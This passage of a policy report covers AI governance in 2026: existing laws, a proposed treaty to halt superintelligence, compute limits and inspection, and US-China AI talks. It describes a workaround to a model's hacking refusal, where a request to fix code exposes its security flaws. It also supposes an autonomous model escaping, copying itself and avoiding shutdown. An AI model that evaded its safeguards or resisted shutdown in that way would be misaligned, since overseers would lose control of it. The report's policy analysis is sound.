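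Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one bill, the October draft, which would have let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered earlier criticism of the company by listing decisions such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Those decisions were costly, but they don't show which bill Anthropic will support when the new Congress meets in January.

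### What existing laws can stop

SB 53 relies on published plans, incident reports and small fines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. An earlier version of the bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and to make them restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act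 mainly covers models on the European market. It can't easily stop a company from training a model in America and using it only for its own research.

In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, the administration was worried about a way round Fable's safeguards. The model refused to hack a server, but someone who asked it to fix some code could use its answer to find the code's security flaws. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic had closed this workaround. thezvi considers that impossible, because a model that can repair a flaw must be able to recognise it. The shutdown had lasted seven days when thezvi wrote. The episode shows that a government can act quickly without a new law, but also that it may demand something no developer can deliver.

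| Measure | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop training? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | Not directly | In force, with some duties delayed |
| US export controls | Yes | Only abroad, by withholding chips | In force |
| Amodei's principles | Yes | Yes | Proposal |
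| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Yes | Bill in Congress |

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the last row. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal rules. Like Amodei's principles, it would not bind developers in other countries.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

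Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most detailed proposal for a worldwide limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, which might last decades. People could keep using existing AI models during the halt.

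The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The agreement has five main parts:

- Limits on training. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and a smaller one would need neither.
- Registration of chips. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
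- Limits on research. The coalition would stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide. Work on narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue.
- Inspection. Inspectors would have access to the monitored chips, and the United States and China could also check each other's compliance independently.
- Responses to cheating. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, its members could use other means to disrupt a project.

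The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), which anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

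The limit on unmonitored chips supports the limit on training. If each of 16 H100s performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but it couldn't exceed the upper limit quickly without many more chips.

Scher and colleagues suggest that ending the halt should require a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among researchers that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. They would introduce the agreement in stages, starting with measures that build trust.

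### What inspectors could detect

Verification is easiest for large facilities. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories make the most advanced ones. The chips also use a lot of electricity. Governments could compare sales records with what they find in data centres, look for unexplained power use and follow up tips from employees. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites.

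Once inspectors have found the chips, they would need to check how the owners are using them, mainly to tell training from inference (running an existing model). Traffic between chips might reveal training, since thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly. For runs that need approval, inspectors would also check that developers used only permitted methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

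At first, inspectors would need physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that devices on the chips could later do more of the monitoring, but these would have to withstand government tampering. If nobody trusted the monitoring, states could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would be much easier to check, but the owners would lose all the benefits of the chips.

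Remote evidence would produce false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suspicious buildings contain a secret project. If remote methods flag nine of those 10 and 5% of the other 990, they will flag about 59 buildings, only nine of which contain a project. A government that acted on this evidence alone would usually be wrong, so inspectors would have to look inside before anyone imposed penalties.

Military sites are harder to inspect, because a government may refuse entry whether or not it has anything to hide. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Research is also harder to check than chips, so inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to forbidden research, so others might notice if some of them disappeared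 into a secret programme.

Inspections can reveal secret cheating, but they can't stop a country that openly leaves the agreement and starts a large training run. The coalition would have to deter that with sanctions or threats.

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. A limit fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the limit was set.

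To keep capability at its original level, the coalition would have to lower both limits every year:

| Years since the agreement | Effective compute under a fixed limit | Training limit needed to hold capability steady | Unmonitored H100s allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

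By the third year, inspectors would have to track individual chips. If the trend continued, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. That might be impossible, and Scher and colleagues consider it morally undesirable. They therefore want to restrict research as well, although they call that "normally a bad idea".

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Other estimates of the usual rate are much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the yearly reduction in compute at 3- to 60-fold. At the 60-fold rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in less than 14 months and would no longer require approval. The agreement's limits on compute could therefore last several years or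 hardly more than one, depending on the rate of progress, which researchers dispute, and on how well the research limits worked.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. He identifies 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible.

| Development | How it would weaken restraint | Could governments reverse it? |
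|---|---|---|
| Existing chips become untraceable | Smugglers, stockpilers and armed forces hide too many | With difficulty |
| New chips become untraceable | More companies and countries make them | With difficulty |
| Owners deceive the chip monitors | Rivals stop trusting the inspections | Yes |
| Distributed training improves | Developers combine many small clusters for one large run | With difficulty |
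| Algorithms improve | Dangerous models need less compute | Almost impossible |
| New methods appear | Developers gain capability without much training compute | Almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | Researchers move abroad or work in secret | With difficulty |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases or steals that model | People can run it on a few chips | Almost impossible |
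| An autonomous model gets loose | It copies itself and avoids shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Society depends on AI | Voters and businesses oppose limits | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against limits, perhaps using AI to persuade people | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Their rivals won't hold back either | Yes |
| Nobody enforces the rules | Cheating carries no penalty | Yes |
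| World politics changes | Power spreads to more states, or the United States and China go to war | With difficulty |

All five developments that are almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software that people can copy. Governments can repair a failed inspection system or pass a law that companies once blocked, but they can't undo the discovery of a better algorithm.

Preventing the training of a dangerous model is especially important because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about a terabyte for the largest publicly downloadable models, so they fit on a cheap hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival, so both would have to monitor inference, the running of trained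 models, from then on. Barnett cites a RAND study of responses to an escaped autonomous model, which considers measures as extreme as shutting down the internet, and even those might fail.

His definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help to develop a more harmful one. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that such a model may already exist or be close, although faster research doesn't have to lead to a catastrophic model. But the draft agreement assumes that people can safely keep using existing models, an assumption that was more plausible in 2025.

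Governments can't wait until someone proves the danger. The most convincing proof would be a test on a dangerous model, and by then someone would already have trained it. The other irreversible steps also come without a clear warning sign. For example, nobody knows how many untraceable chips would be too many. If there were a 10% chance each year of one of these steps happening, governments that waited five years would have only a 59% chance of still being able to act.

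Barnett doesn't give such probabilities, so his paper shows how the option could disappear but not how soon. His reasoning could also justify almost any early restriction, but his recommendations are modest. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, require reports on what AI systems can do and start talks with rivals. These steps would be much less burdensome than a halt and would also be useful for milder rules. They would still have drawbacks. For example, he suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead and so depend more on a few large cloud companies.

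### Objections to a treaty

If one country stops alone, its rivals can overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want every country to join, and think the two leading powers could persuade or pressure almost all of them to do so. That is plausible for countries that need imported chips, but less so for a country that could make its own.

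According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Amodei would slow AI development only as far as America's lead allows, and would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Export controls could help a later agreement by keeping chips in fewer places, but they could also harm it by giving China a reason to build its own supply chain and distrust American offers.

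In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states might build AI first, applies only if some countries don't join the pause. His other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, would apply even if everyone joined, so he may oppose a worldwide pause too. Yet in January he reportedly favoured a pause if every competitor took part. thezvi wants him to say plainly which view he holds.

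Some people fear the enforcement more than the technology. A system that tracks researchers and computers could help a government spy on its critics, and the draft would give two governments great influence over AI everywhere. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They think that narrow rules, openness and shared control among countries would reduce the danger of abuse. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who thinks it is distant would be accepting a definite harm from surveillance in return for a speculative benefit.

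Enforcement could also lead to war. In extreme cases, countries might have to use military force against a project, with the same risk of escalation as the sabotage threats described earlier. An agreement could make force less likely by defining cheating in advance and letting inspectors check before anyone attacks. But it would also oblige countries to confront violators, possibly including nuclear-armed ones. Whether an agreement would make the world safer overall depends on how often countries would otherwise threaten each other's projects.

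Another objection is that chips would accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterward. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year pause, developers could train with 32 times as much compute as soon as the pause ended. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would increase by a factor of 32 × 243, or almost 7,800. Limits on research would prevent most of that jump, and the coalition could reduce it further by raising the training limit gradually. Chip production might also slow if nobody could use chips to train larger models.

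None of this helps if a country suddenly leaves the agreement and uses the chips it already has. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep both so that people could go on using AI, and would rely on inspections and enforcement to prevent a breakout. That makes their plan easier to accept, but leaves less time to respond if it fails.

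The political will for a treaty may not come until after a disaster. Scher and colleagues admit it doesn't exist now, and wrote their treaty text partly so that leaders will have something ready if a crisis changes their minds. But a disaster serious enough to persuade them might involve a model that people had already copied. It could also lead to hasty rules, such as the demand in June that Anthropic fix something it probably couldn't. A smaller accident could be more useful, because people would still have time to respond. The 2026 incidents did little damage, but several proposed laws and talks between the United States and China followed them.

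### The US-China channel

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, as well as the dialogue on AI mentioned earlier. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts, neither of which limits what anyone may build. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

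The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power network, China might think the American government had attacked it. A quick warning could help if China believed it. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

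On 10 or 11 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Public reports up to early December did not show that the incident channel had opened.

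| Step | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks about risks | Learn what the other side fears | Agreed |
| Incident channel | Avoid mistaking an accident for an attack | Agreed, but apparently not yet working |
| Shared testing methods | Learn how the other side judges a model | Expected by Bessent |
| Lists of large data centres | Make later inspections possible | Recommended by Barnett |
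| Inspection of chips | Detect secret training | Only in proposals |
| Limits on training and research | Prevent dangerous models | Only in proposals |

Amodei has suggested an intermediate step, in which the United States and China would agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compares this to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles, and considers it only just possible. A speed limit would restrict companies less than a halt, but could be harder to verify. Inspectors can enforce a limit on training by finding large groups of chips and checking whether their owners are training a model. To enforce a speed limit, they would also need to know whether a company was using its newest model to design the next one or to answer customers' questions. An evaluator working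 inside the company might know, but it's hard to imagine either country letting the other's inspectors in.

The two governments were far from such an agreement in November. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same day, a new American rule began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
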